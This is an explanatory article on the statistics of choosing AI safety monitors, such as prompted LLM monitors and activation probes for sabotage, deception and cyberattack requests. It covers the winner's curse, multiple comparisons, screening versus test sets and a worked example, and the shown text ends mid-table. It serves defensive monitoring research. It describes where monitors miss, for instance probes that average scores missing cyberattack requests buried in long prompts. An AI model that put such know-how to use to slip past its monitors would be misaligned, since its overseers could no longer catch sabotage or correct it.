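# Choosing among many detectors: the winner's curse and multiple comparisons in selecting AI safety monitors

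## Detectors, their scores and what it means to choose one

In AI safety, a detector is a system that scores a case for some harmful property, such as deception, sabotage or help with a cyberattack. The case may be the transcript of an AI agent's work, a single output, or the internal state of a model while it produces that output. A monitor is a detector that watches an AI system. Developers usually make many versions of a detector, test them all on a limited set of labeled cases, and keep the one that performs best. This practice runs into two old statistical problems. The first is the winner's curse, which means that the top version's true performance tends to be lower than its measured performance. The second is the problem of multiple comparisons, which means that a team that makes many comparisons has more opportunities to find a difference that is only due to chance.

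AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). There are too many transcripts for people to read themselves. One Anthropic investigation involved 481 million, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026). The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) therefore has several automated layers, from lightweight detectors to investigating agents, followed by a human response. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% and proposes that outside evaluators check whether such rates are accurate. Their accuracy depends partly on how the developer chose the monitor.

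### Where the candidates come from

One common kind of monitor is a prompted large language model (LLM). *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as an LLM paired with a prompt. The LLM reads what an agent did, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Changing either the prompt or the LLM produces a different monitor, so the 15 prompts and three LLMs in the paper's search made 45 monitors.

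The other common kind is an activation probe. While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes need very little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use about a million times less compute than LLM monitors of similar accuracy.

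A probe yields a score for every token, and these must be pooled into one score for the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways, including the mean, the maximum and the last token's score. The choice can greatly affect a probe's error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes for cyberattack requests, including requests buried in very long prompts. The probe missed 99% of the buried attacks when its scores were averaged over the prompt. It missed under 2% when the peak of a moving average was used instead, but it also flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts, up from 0.5%.

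Because these choices multiply, six training datasets and a model with 80 layers gave Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) 480 probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) searches over layers, four ways of pooling and three settings of a training constant, so every layer adds twelve probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares four probe architectures, from a linear probe to a small transformer. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their main probe designs from 100 random starting points.

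The last part of a detector is its threshold, the score above which it flags a case. A candidate is one of the detectors being compared, with its model, prompt or layer, pooling rule and threshold all fixed, so the same probe with two different thresholds counts as two candidates.

### An example, and the rates that describe it

Suppose a company wants to catch covert sabotage by its coding agents. It already uses one monitor, the incumbent, and its engineers have built 20 candidates that might replace it: ten prompted monitors (five prompts, two LLMs) and ten probes (five layers, two ways of pooling). They fixed every threshold in advance on separate harmless transcripts, aiming to flag about 1% of harmless work. They also have two sets of labelled transcripts that they didn't use to build any of the monitors. The screening set has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless transcripts. The test set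 has 400 harmful and 4,000 harmless ones, and nobody has yet run a candidate on it. The example is invented, and for simplicity the labels are correct and the transcripts are independent draws from the kind of work the agents do.

On the screening set, the incumbent gives these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

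The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. (Medical papers call the true positive rate sensitivity, and use specificity for one minus the false positive rate.) Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates, because a detector that never flagged anything would still classify 91% of these transcripts correctly, compared with 96% for the incumbent.

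The false positive rate has to be low because harmful cases are rare in real use. If 10 in every 100,000 transcripts contained sabotage, the incumbent would catch about seven of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Some false alarms affect users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) discusses users whose harmful request the AI system was about to decline anyway. Monitors flag a large share of these users, which in deployment could lead to an interruption or a human review with no harm to prevent.

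Researchers often compare scoring methods before anyone sets a threshold. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, from strictest to loosest, and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

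Most of that area comes from false positive rates that no one could live with. The best probe in the study by McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Partial AUROC answers this by counting only the left-hand end of the curve. Storf and colleagues take false positive rates from 0 to 0.20 and divide the area by the width of that window:

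partial AUROC = (1 / 0.20) × ∫ TPR(f) df, for f from 0 to 0.20

where TPR(f) is the true positive rate at false positive rate f. A perfect monitor scores 1.0 and random scoring gets 0.1. Even this window is generous, since its right-hand edge means flagging a fifth of all harmless work.

Other teams build how serious each kind of error is into the score. Kramár and colleagues average error rates over several datasets and weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Which candidate is best therefore depends on the score, which a team should choose before it sees any results. The company in the example has already set its thresholds to aim for the same false positive rate, so it ranks candidates by their true positive rate.

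### Why a measured rate is not the true rate

The incumbent flagged 70 of these 100 harmful transcripts, but it might have flagged 66 or 75 of another 100. Its true rate is the share it would flag in the whole population of harmful transcripts. Sampling error is the difference between the measured rate and the true rate that comes from which transcripts happened to be sampled.

The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For a true rate p and n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 cases and 2.3 points with 400, so quadrupling the number of cases halves the error.

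A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. A common approximation for a rate is the measured value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This gives an interval of 61% to 79% for the incumbent's true positive rate. If the incumbent also flagged 70% of the harmful transcripts in the test set, the interval would narrow to about 65.5% to 74.5%.

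Many scores have no convenient formula for a confidence interval, so researchers use the bootstrap. They draw cases at random from their own sample, with replacement, and recompute the score. They repeat this about a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) does this for a separation score based on 16 pairs of prompts. Of 42 combinations of model and concept, 26 had an interval that straddled the reference mark for a pass, so a different 16 pairs could easily have changed the verdict for those combinations.

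A null hypothesis is the claim that there is nothing to find, which a test then tries to refute. If the company takes 70% as a fixed bar, its null hypothesis is that a given candidate's true positive rate is no higher than 70%. *A Multiple Testing Framework for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies with Co-Primary Endpoints* (Westphal, Zapf and Brannath, 2020) allows candidates to be compared with either a fixed bar or an established procedure whose performance the study also has to estimate. An incumbent detector is an established procedure, which makes the test somewhat harder.

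The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose the candidate flags 78 of the 100 harmful transcripts. A detector with a true rate of exactly 70% would flag 78 or more in 4.8% of such samples, so the p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. This does not mean that the candidate has a 95% chance of being better. The calculation also assumes that the company chose this one candidate before it looked at any scores.

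None of these quantities measures the error caused by an unrepresentative sample. If the labelled transcripts contain only clumsy sabotage, collecting ten times as many will give a more precise estimate of how well a detector catches clumsy sabotage, but won't show how well it catches subtler kinds. Kramár and colleagues partly guard against this by testing on kinds of prompt that differ from those in their training and validation data.

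### Three uses of data, and one target

Labelled data can serve three purposes. Developers use training data to build a detector, either by fitting a probe's weights or by rewriting a prompt until it works. They use a screening set to decide which candidates go forward, and these candidates are called survivors. They use a test set to test the survivors and estimate their performance. Machine-learning papers mostly call the screening set a validation or development set, and some also use it to set thresholds.

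The sets are kept apart because a detector's score means less if the same data helped train or select it. A probe may have fitted accidents of its training cases that will not recur, and a detector that passed screening did so partly because the screening cases happened to suit it. *4Cast Lab* (2026) describes a forecasting application that chooses a model by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and scoring on the rest, then averaging the scores) and uses the test set only once, after the choice. Because the test cases had no influence on which model won, comparing the winner with a benchmark is a valid test of a single hypothesis fixed in advance.

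The test concerns the particular detector the company will install, with its specific weights or prompt and its threshold. The company needs to know the probability that this detector flags a harmful transcript and the probability that it flags a harmless one. Westphal and colleagues likewise define their target as the performance of a specific trained model, not of the algorithm that produced it.

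Plenty of research compares ways of building detectors rather than individual trained detectors. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) distinguishes comparing fitted models from comparing learning algorithms, which also requires accounting for variation between training sets. The main significance analysis by Kramár and colleagues makes the second kind of comparison. It estimates how often one probe design would beat another if a team trained 100 versions of each from different starting points and kept the version of each that did best on validation data. That estimate is useful for deciding which design to work on next, but the company could not use it to determine whether the probe it has already trained beats the incumbent. If the engineers retrain that probe on more data after choosing it, they have a new detector, and the old score is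 only a rough guide to its performance.

### Which is best, and how good is it?

The company has two questions, and it is easy to treat them as one because a single table of scores seems to answer both.

Choosing the best detector depends on the differences between the candidates' scores. All the candidates are tested on the same transcripts, so a hard batch lowers all their scores and may not change the ranking. The choice can also hardly matter. Kramár and colleagues found that their selected design beat one close rival in 51% of bootstrap comparisons and another in 48%, and they write that identifying a single best design would take more seeds or a larger evaluation set. A team in that position can pick any of the three and lose little in score.

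The question "How good is it?" is about one detector's actual rates. The company needs the answer to decide how many reviewers to hire, or to tell an outside evaluator how much sabotage would slip through. It might pick the best of its 20 candidates and still report a catch rate several points too high, if it quotes the score it used to choose that detector. It might also estimate very accurately that one candidate catches 80% of sabotage, but not know whether another, which it never ran on the test set, would have caught 85%.

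To choose a detector, the company needs to test the differences between detectors on the same transcripts, allowing for how many differences it looked at. It then needs to report an estimate and an interval for the chosen detector, either from transcripts that weren't used to choose it or with a correction for their use.

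## How picking the top scorer inflates its score

Suppose each of the company's 20 candidates would catch 80% of all sabotage. On the screening set's 100 harmful transcripts, one might still catch 76, another 83, and the top scorer perhaps 87. If the company installs the top scorer and plans for a catch rate of 87%, it will miss 20% of sabotage, not the 13% it expected.

### Why the top score is biased when no single score is

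A measured score is unbiased if its sampling error averages zero over repeated samples of transcripts. Each of the 20 candidates has an unbiased score, and so would a candidate that the company picked at random. The top scorer's measured score is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come top when its sampling error raises its score. When the true scores are all equal, the company always installs the candidate whose error is most favorable.

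Optimism is the selected candidate's measured score minus its true score. To work out its average size, we can assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard error σ. With a true rate of 80% and 100 cases, σ is 4 percentage points. If each error has probability F(x) of falling below x, the highest of k errors falls below x with probability F(x)^k, because all k must do so. One candidate has a 2.3% chance of measuring above 88%, which is two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.977^20, or about 37%.

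The same reasoning gives the average of the highest error. In units of the standard error, it is

m(k) = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the area to its left. Any one of the k errors can land at x, and the other k − 1 must then land below it. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out this derivation for any distribution of errors. Average optimism is σ × m(k), which for the company's 100 harmful transcripts comes to:

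| Equally good candidates, k | m(k) | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, errors correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 10.0 points | 5.5 points |

The figure of 7.5 points for 20 independent candidates uses the normal curve as an approximation. An exact calculation with whole transcripts gives a little over 7 points.

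The optimism grows fastest over the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to five adds 4.7 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only another 2.5. For 480 candidates, the number of probes that Nguyen and colleagues compared, m(k) is only about 3.0. More data reduces the optimism by lowering σ. A company that went from 20 candidates to 100 would need about 1.8 times as many harmful transcripts to keep the optimism the same. Extra harmless transcripts wouldn't reduce it, because the company ranks its candidates by true positive rate.

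### Errors that candidates share

Independent errors are a poor assumption here, because a hard batch of transcripts lowers the scores of all 20 candidates.

Split each candidate's error into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own. If the errors of every pair have correlation r, the shared part has variance rσ² and the candidate's own part has variance (1 − r)σ². The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it can't change which candidate wins, and over repeated samples it averages zero. Only the candidates' own errors compete, which gives

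average optimism = σ × √(1 − r) × m(k)

With r = 0.7, the top score among the 20 candidates is 4.1 points too high. Hu and Tang (2026) use the same split in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* for a language model that rewrites its own instructions, where all the candidate rewrites are scored on the same test items.

The company can estimate r from its own results by counting discordant cases, where one of two candidates is right and the other is wrong. Two candidates that each catch 80% of the 100 harmful transcripts would disagree on about 32 of them if their errors were independent, and on about ten if r were 0.7. The correlation will vary between pairs. Probes on neighboring layers probably miss many of the same transcripts, while a probe and a prompted monitor may not.

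Correlation lowers the average optimism, but it doesn't make any one result more trustworthy, because the error that classifiers share still affects the winner's score even though it no longer favors the winner. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, simulated 1,000 classifiers that were each right 90% of the time, on a test set of 3,000 cases. With independent errors, the top score averaged 91.7%. With a pairwise correlation of 0.36, it averaged 91.4%, as the formula predicts. But the top score also varied about twice as much from one simulated test set to the next, so the upper end of its 95% range was 92.1% in both cases.

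### When some candidates really are better

So far the company could only misjudge how good its choice was. Once the candidates differ in true quality, it can also choose the wrong one. Selection loss is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the one selected. Take three candidates and three different samples of transcripts:

| | True rate | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
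| Candidate A | 84% | 82% | **90%** | 78% |
| Candidate B | 80% | **87%** | 83% | **79%** |
| Candidate C | 78% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Optimism | | 7 points | 6 points | −1 point |
| Selection loss | | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |

The company picks the right detector with sample 2 but overstates its catch rate by 6 points. Sample 3 leads it to pick the wrong detector, though its estimate of that detector's catch rate is almost exactly right. Adding 5 points to every score in a sample would raise the optimism by 5 points but would not change the selection loss.

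The top measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best candidate, and that candidate's score is unbiased. So the top score is on average at least as high as the best true score, as Ben-Haim proves for unbiased scores of any distribution. This means average optimism is never smaller than average selection loss. A team that has removed most of its optimism by collecting more data therefore has little reason to worry about having picked the wrong candidate.

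How big each one is depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose that the true rates of the 20 candidates vary around 80% with a standard deviation s of 3 points, again in a bell curve, and that the errors are independent with a standard error of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. The share of their variance that reflects true quality is

λ = s² / (s² + σ²) = 9/25 = 0.36

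On average, the top score is 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points above 80%. Only 36% of that lead comes from a higher true rate, so the top scorer's true rate is about 83.4%. The optimism is therefore 6.0 points, down from 7.5 when all the candidates were equal. The highest true rate among the 20 is about 85.6%, so the selection loss is 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, optimism falls to 2.4 points and selection loss to 1.1.

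Selection loss is zero when all the candidates are equally good, and also when they differ so much that noise can't hide the best one. In this model it peaks in between, when s is about 0.8 times σ, which is almost exactly where the example falls. So with 20 candidates and 100 harmful transcripts, the top scorer's true catch rate is, in the worst case, about 2 points below the best candidate's on average. If the company believes the top score, its planning can be off by three times as much.

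Hu and Tang checked this kind of calculation on real prompts. They had Qwen language models write four new versions of an instruction at a time and scored the versions on a small selection set and on separate cases. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average version was real, depending on the model and the task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted share was off by an average of 0.06 when they assumed that quality differences followed a bell curve, and by 0.03 when they used the actual distribution, in which a few rewrites were disastrous. The predictions used the separate scores as an input, so the result supports the formula but doesn't show that a team could have made the prediction from its selection set alone.

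### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a manager who always chooses the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their "expected disappointment" is what this section calls average optimism.

Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values are equally spaced. Their first published disappointment figures for it were too low, and they corrected them in Smith and Winkler (2007). If the gap between neighboring options equals the standard error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, not 0.22 as first printed, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. For the company, a gap of that size would mean three candidates with true rates of 76%, 80% and 84%. Even then, it would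 overstate the rate of its chosen detector by about 2 points on average and pick a worse detector more than a quarter of the time.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where several bidders estimate the value of the same item and the one who overestimates it most tends to win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the auction and the choice among models from one formula. He also points out that among ten bidders, one with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. The same problem arises when a team tests some detectors on less data than others, because the least tested ones have the largest errors and so the best chance of an extreme score.

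Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says that picking the top scorer is not a mistake; the problem is the naive estimate of what that choice is worth. If the company has tested all its candidates on the same transcripts and has no other information about them, the top scorer is still its best choice.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst first writes down a prior, a distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate to give a posterior mean, the average true value given the data. With bell curves and independent errors this is

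posterior mean = prior mean + λ × (measured score − prior mean)

For the top score of 89.3% in the example, the posterior mean is 80 + 0.36 × 9.3, or about 83.4%, which matches the winner's average true rate. The curse disappears because the posterior mean already takes the measured scores into account, so learning which one was highest adds no information.

Shrinking the scores toward the average doesn't change their ranking if all the candidates have the same prior and the same amount of test data, but it can change which one is best to choose if the amounts of data differ. Suppose one candidate caught 23 of 25 harmful transcripts (92%) and another caught 352 of 400 (88%). Using standard errors of 8 and 2 points, the first has a posterior mean of 81.5% and the second 85.5%, so the company should prefer the second.

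Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. The company could estimate it from the scores. Their variance is 25, and sampling error accounts for 16 of that, which leaves 9 for differences in true quality. With only 20 candidates, that estimate is rough, and using it is one of several ways to correct a winner's score.

### Choosing among classifiers that know nothing

Optimism is hard to observe directly because nobody knows the true scores of real detectors. Researchers can measure it by destroying the signal in the data, so that every classifier's true performance is known to be no better than guessing.

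In *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, Boulesteix and Strobl (2009) used two medical data sets of gene activity. The first had 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumors, and the second had 102 prostate samples, 52 of them cancerous. They shuffled the labels 20 times, which removed any real link between gene activity and the labels. After each shuffle, they ran 124 classifiers, made up of ten standard methods with different settings and ways of selecting genes, and recorded the lowest cross-validated error rate.

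The median of these lowest error rates was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data, compared with 43% and 52% across all the classifiers and shuffles. Someone who reported only the best colon classifier would seem to have found a weak but real test for cancer, since always guessing "tumor" is wrong 35% of the time. Most of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and also choosing their settings made it only moderately worse. A team that tries just a few very different approaches can therefore get a biased result even if it doesn't tune them.

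They also ran the 124 classifiers on the real labels, using random subsets of the samples. The lowest error rate stayed at 12–13% for the colon data and 5–6% for the prostate data, even when they dropped 40% of the samples. With less data, the individual classifiers got worse, but their error rates also became noisier, which made the luckiest one look better. These two effects roughly canceled out, so the best score among many classifiers can stay the same even when there is too little data.

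### Benchmark records

A record on a public benchmark is also the best of many scores. As an extreme case, Møllersen and Holsbø calculate that if 1,000 classifiers each guess 20 fair coin flips, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right.

In their simulation with 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, they then add a newcomer with a true accuracy of 91.05%, a significant improvement by the usual standards. The newcomer has only a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%, the average top score among the original 1,000. The company could have the same problem if its incumbent won an earlier contest and the engineers still quote its winning score. A better candidate would then look worse. The engineers can avoid this by running the incumbent again on the same new transcripts as the candidates.

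When the simulated classifiers had true accuracies spread evenly from 87.5% to 90%, the average record fell to 91.3%. When their errors were also correlated, it fell to 91.0%. Møllersen and Holsbø measure bias as the record minus the best true accuracy, which equals optimism minus selection loss. The record therefore overstates the record holder's own accuracy by more than this bias.

The inflation is much larger for AUROC when one class is rare. They simulated 1,000 independent classifiers with a true AUROC of 0.90 on 3,000 cases, of which only 51 were positive. The top AUROC averaged 0.956. Test sets for monitors often have thousands of harmless cases and only a few dozen harmful ones, so the total number of cases is a poor guide to how noisy the scores are. In a real melanoma competition where under 2% of cases were positive, their adjustment lowers the winning AUROC from 0.949 to about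 0.90. This overcorrects because it treats the entries as independent.

### Overfitting the selection criterion

All of this assumes a fixed list of candidates, but developers or their software often keep adjusting a detector as long as its score on the selection data improves. By 2010, machine learning researchers generally knew that a model could overfit its training data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argued that the field had paid too little attention to the same problem in the choice of a model's settings.

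They generated 1,000 small data sets of 64 cases each and tuned a classifier on each one, step by step, to lower its cross-validated error. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, as the tuning started to fit chance patterns in the 64 cases.

They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simple version had one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version had one for each feature. The flexible version can match the simple one by making all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. But the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most data sets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On heart disease data, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but was wrong 22.8% of the time, against 16.7%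 for the simple one. They concluded that a criterion for choosing settings needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be unbiased. A bias that adds 5 points to every candidate's score, for example, doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

Automatic prompt rewriting is a recent version of this kind of search. Hu and Tang let Qwen models revise an instruction for up to 20 rounds and keep any revision that scored higher on the selection set. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on 600 separate items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When they started a newer model from an instruction that was already good, the average reported gains with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0 points.

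Tuning doesn't usually go that badly. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven large collections of tuning runs. Among runs in which tuning had improved true performance at some point, the final choice was no worse than any earlier front-runner in about 60%. In about 10%, it was worse than the first setting tried. Larger data sets and repeated cross-validation reduced both optimism and selection loss.

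Schneider and colleagues also found a case where optimism and selection loss moved in opposite directions. When tuning used AUROC and a single split into training and validation data, drawing a new split for each setting raised optimism by about 0.055 but lowered selection loss by about 0.006. The correlation formula would suggest the higher optimism, since settings scored on different cases share less of their error. The formula alone would also predict a higher selection loss, and Schneider and colleagues attribute the improvement to a hedging effect of using many splits. A team that compared the two procedures by how far their winners' scores fell on new data would have rejected the one that chose better settings.

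## Screening the candidates on separate data

The company can keep luck in the screening out of its final claims by testing the survivors on separate transcripts. It screens all M = 20 candidates on the first set, runs only the S survivors and the incumbent on the test set, and bases its claims on the test results alone.

Suppose the top candidate flagged 88 of the 100 harmful transcripts in the screening set. The next three flagged 87, 86 and 85, and none of the others flagged more than 83. The top four each flagged close to 1% of the harmless transcripts, so the company moves them to the next stage. Two are prompted monitors and two are probes.

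### Why the correction counts only the survivors

A team that tests several detectors has to demand stronger evidence for each one. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false claim among all the comparisons made. To keep it at 5% or less, the company can divide 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value below the result. (The Holm and maxT corrections are less strict ways to reach the same goal.) The company started with 20 candidates but only needs to divide by four. Take the claim that a candidate's true positive rate is above 70%:

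1. Fix the screening results. They determine the list of survivors, and the test transcripts had no influence on it. The four survivors' test scores therefore behave as if the company had named those four before it saw any data.
2. If a survivor's true rate is 70% or lower, its p-value falls below 1.25% at most 1.25% of the time. With four survivors, the chance of at least one false claim is at most 4 × 1.25% = 5%.
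3. The company makes no claim about the 16 candidates it dropped, so it can't make a false one about them. The 5% limit therefore holds for all 20.
4. Other screening results would have given another list, but the same reasoning applies to every list.

In symbols, adding up over all the lists that screening could produce,

P(false claim) = Σ P(list) × P(false claim | list) ≤ Σ P(list) × 5% = 5%

Westphal and Brannath (2020), in *Evaluation of multiple prediction models*, formalize this with one test for all M models, in which every dropped model fails automatically. They think a team should care about this larger test because the team wants to know whether any of its original models is good enough.

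Dividing by four instead of 20 lowers the passing threshold only slightly. With 400 harmful test transcripts, a survivor needs a measured rate of about 75.1% to pass, compared with about 76.4% if the company tested all 20 candidates. The reduction in monitor runs is larger, from 88,000 on the test set for 20 candidates to 17,600 for four.

The argument works for any screening method. The company can look at the screening results as often as it likes, or drop a monitor because it costs too much. It can also retrain the surviving probes with the screening data added, as Westphal and colleagues do with their models. Once it opens the test set, though, it can't change the survivors. Westphal and colleagues point out that writing down the training recipe doesn't fully specify a model, because the final weights often depend on a random starting point. For a prompted monitor, the company would have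 to fix the prompt, the exact version of the LLM and the threshold.

If several survivors pass, the company can choose among them on any grounds, including price and their combined scores on both sets. The 5% limit covers all its claims at once, so it holds whichever passing monitor the company installs. But the limit applies only to false claims, and the best of the 20 candidates may be among the 16 that the company dropped.

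### What goes wrong when the stages share cases

Step 1 fails if the company tests the survivors on transcripts it also used to choose them. Suppose all 20 candidates have a true rate of exactly 70% and make independent errors. The company picks the top scorer on the screening set and tests it on the same 100 harmful transcripts. As in the earlier example, a single candidate has a 4.8% chance of flagging 78 or more and so passing at the 5% level. For the top scorer of 20, the chance is 1 − 0.952^20, or about 63%.

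Adding the 100 screening transcripts to the 400 test transcripts is a more tempting mistake, because 500 cases give a smaller standard error than 400. The top scorer's screening score is about 8.6 points too high on average, which raises its combined score by 1.7 points. The chance of a false claim is then about 19%, even though four-fifths of the transcripts were not used for screening.

The company could safely use all 500 transcripts if it divided by 20. That would count every candidate as tested, so how it picked the finalists wouldn't matter.

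Two sets can also overlap without sharing a transcript. If the engineers wrote five versions of each sabotage scenario and divided the transcripts at random, most scenarios would end up in both sets. A candidate that happened to do well on a scenario in screening would probably do well on it again in the test. The engineers should put all versions of a scenario in the same set.

### How many to carry forward

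The usual advice in machine learning is to test only the candidate that did best in screening. Because only one detector is tested, the result needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

The company used a more generous rule, which Westphal and Brannath recommend, and kept every candidate within one standard error of the top score. At 88 out of 100, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the company kept every candidate that scored at least 85. The rule keeps more candidates when the screening set is small or the scores are close. But it's a rule of thumb, because judging whether two candidates really differ requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. This is σ√(2(1 − r)), where σ is the standard error of each score and r is the correlation between their errors. One standard error of the top score equals 0.7 standard errors of the difference if r is 0, and 1.3 if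 r is 0.7. The rule therefore keeps relatively more candidates when their errors are similar. It also doesn't depend on the size of the test set.

An older rule with almost the same name, which RDocumentation attributes to Breiman and colleagues (1984), is to pick the simplest model within one standard error of the best. It yields one finalist and is meant to avoid overfitting.

A team can also decide in advance how many candidates to keep, such as the top five or the top 10%. This makes the amount of testing predictable, but the cutoff may fall between two candidates with nearly the same score.

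Westphal and colleagues propose choosing S by simulating the test before running it. They want the detector that the team finally installs to be as good as possible on average. For the top S candidates, this expected final performance is

EFP(S) = Σ θ_m × P(candidate m wins the test), for m from 1 to S

where θ_m is the true performance of candidate m. With too few finalists, the team may leave out a good candidate that was unlucky in screening. With too many, a mediocre one may win the test by luck. The team doesn't know the true performances, so the algorithm draws plausible values for them:

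1. Rank the candidates by how strongly the screening data suggest that they meet the required true and false positive rates.
2. Combine the screening data with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. The resulting posterior also describes how often the candidates are right on the same cases.
3. Draw a set of true rates for all the candidates from this posterior.
4. Draw the scores they would get on a test set of the planned size.
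5. For each S, find which of the top S candidates wins this simulated test, and record its true performance from step 3.
6. Repeat a few hundred times and average the results for each S.

In their example, the screening set has 100 cases and the planned test set has 200. Performance is the smaller of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. Over 500 simulated tests, average performance was highest with 30 finalists, at 82.51%. With 15 it was 82.49%, and the simulation's standard error was 0.17 points. Westphal and colleagues take the smallest number of finalists whose average is within one standard error of the maximum, so they chose 15. This halves the number of tests to correct for and barely lowers expected performance. A larger test set allows more finalists before average performance starts to fall.

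The 82.49% is probably too high as a forecast. A uniform prior for each candidate hardly pulls the top scores back toward the average, so the simulation starts with much of the winner's curse still in it. Westphal and colleagues raise this problem when they discuss using screening results as a prior for the test itself, and say such a prior would need correcting for selection. The algorithm is better suited to comparing values of S than to predicting how good the winner will be.

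The company would also have to adjust the definition of performance, which is the lower of the catch rate and one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 80% of sabotage and flags 1% of harmless work scores 80%, and it would still score 80% if it flagged 15%. Westphal and colleagues allow for an offset between the two rates. If the company requires a catch rate of at least 70% and a false positive rate of at most 1%, it would subtract 29 points from one minus the false positive rate before taking the lower value. A rise in the false positive rate above 1% would then count as much as an equal fall in the catch rate below 70%.

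### What the simulations found

Westphal and Brannath compared these rules on artificial data, where they could measure each model's true accuracy on 100,000 extra cases. They did 5,000 runs for each of many settings. In each run they trained 100 versions of a logistic regression on 200 or 400 cases, ranked them by cross-validation and tested the survivors on 100 to 800 new cases. The one-standard-error rule kept a median of eight models. Compared with testing only the top model, it raised the probability of a successful test by up to 10 percentage points and slightly improved the accuracy of the final choice. Testing all 100 models usually made success less likely than testing one.

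A larger study, with four kinds of learning algorithm, followed in *Improving Model Selection by Employing the Test Data* (Westphal and Brannath, 2019). *Simulation Study* (Westphal) gives its full results for 72,000 runs with 40, 100 or 200 candidates. When the test set was as large as the screening set, the one-standard-error rule improved the final model's accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point and raised the probability of success by up to 20 points. On average, accuracy peaked with 10 to 15 finalists. The older rule, which picks the simplest model within one standard error, did no better than picking the top model.

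Westphal and colleagues then turned to the case closest to the company's, in which a detector has to meet a requirement on both error rates. They trained 200 candidates per run and screened them on 100 or 200 cases. They used 24,000 runs to tune their algorithm and a separate 120,000 to evaluate it. The results for test sets of 800 cases were:

| | Top candidate only | Within one standard error | Highest expected final performance | Truly best candidate |
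|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number tested | 1.7 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
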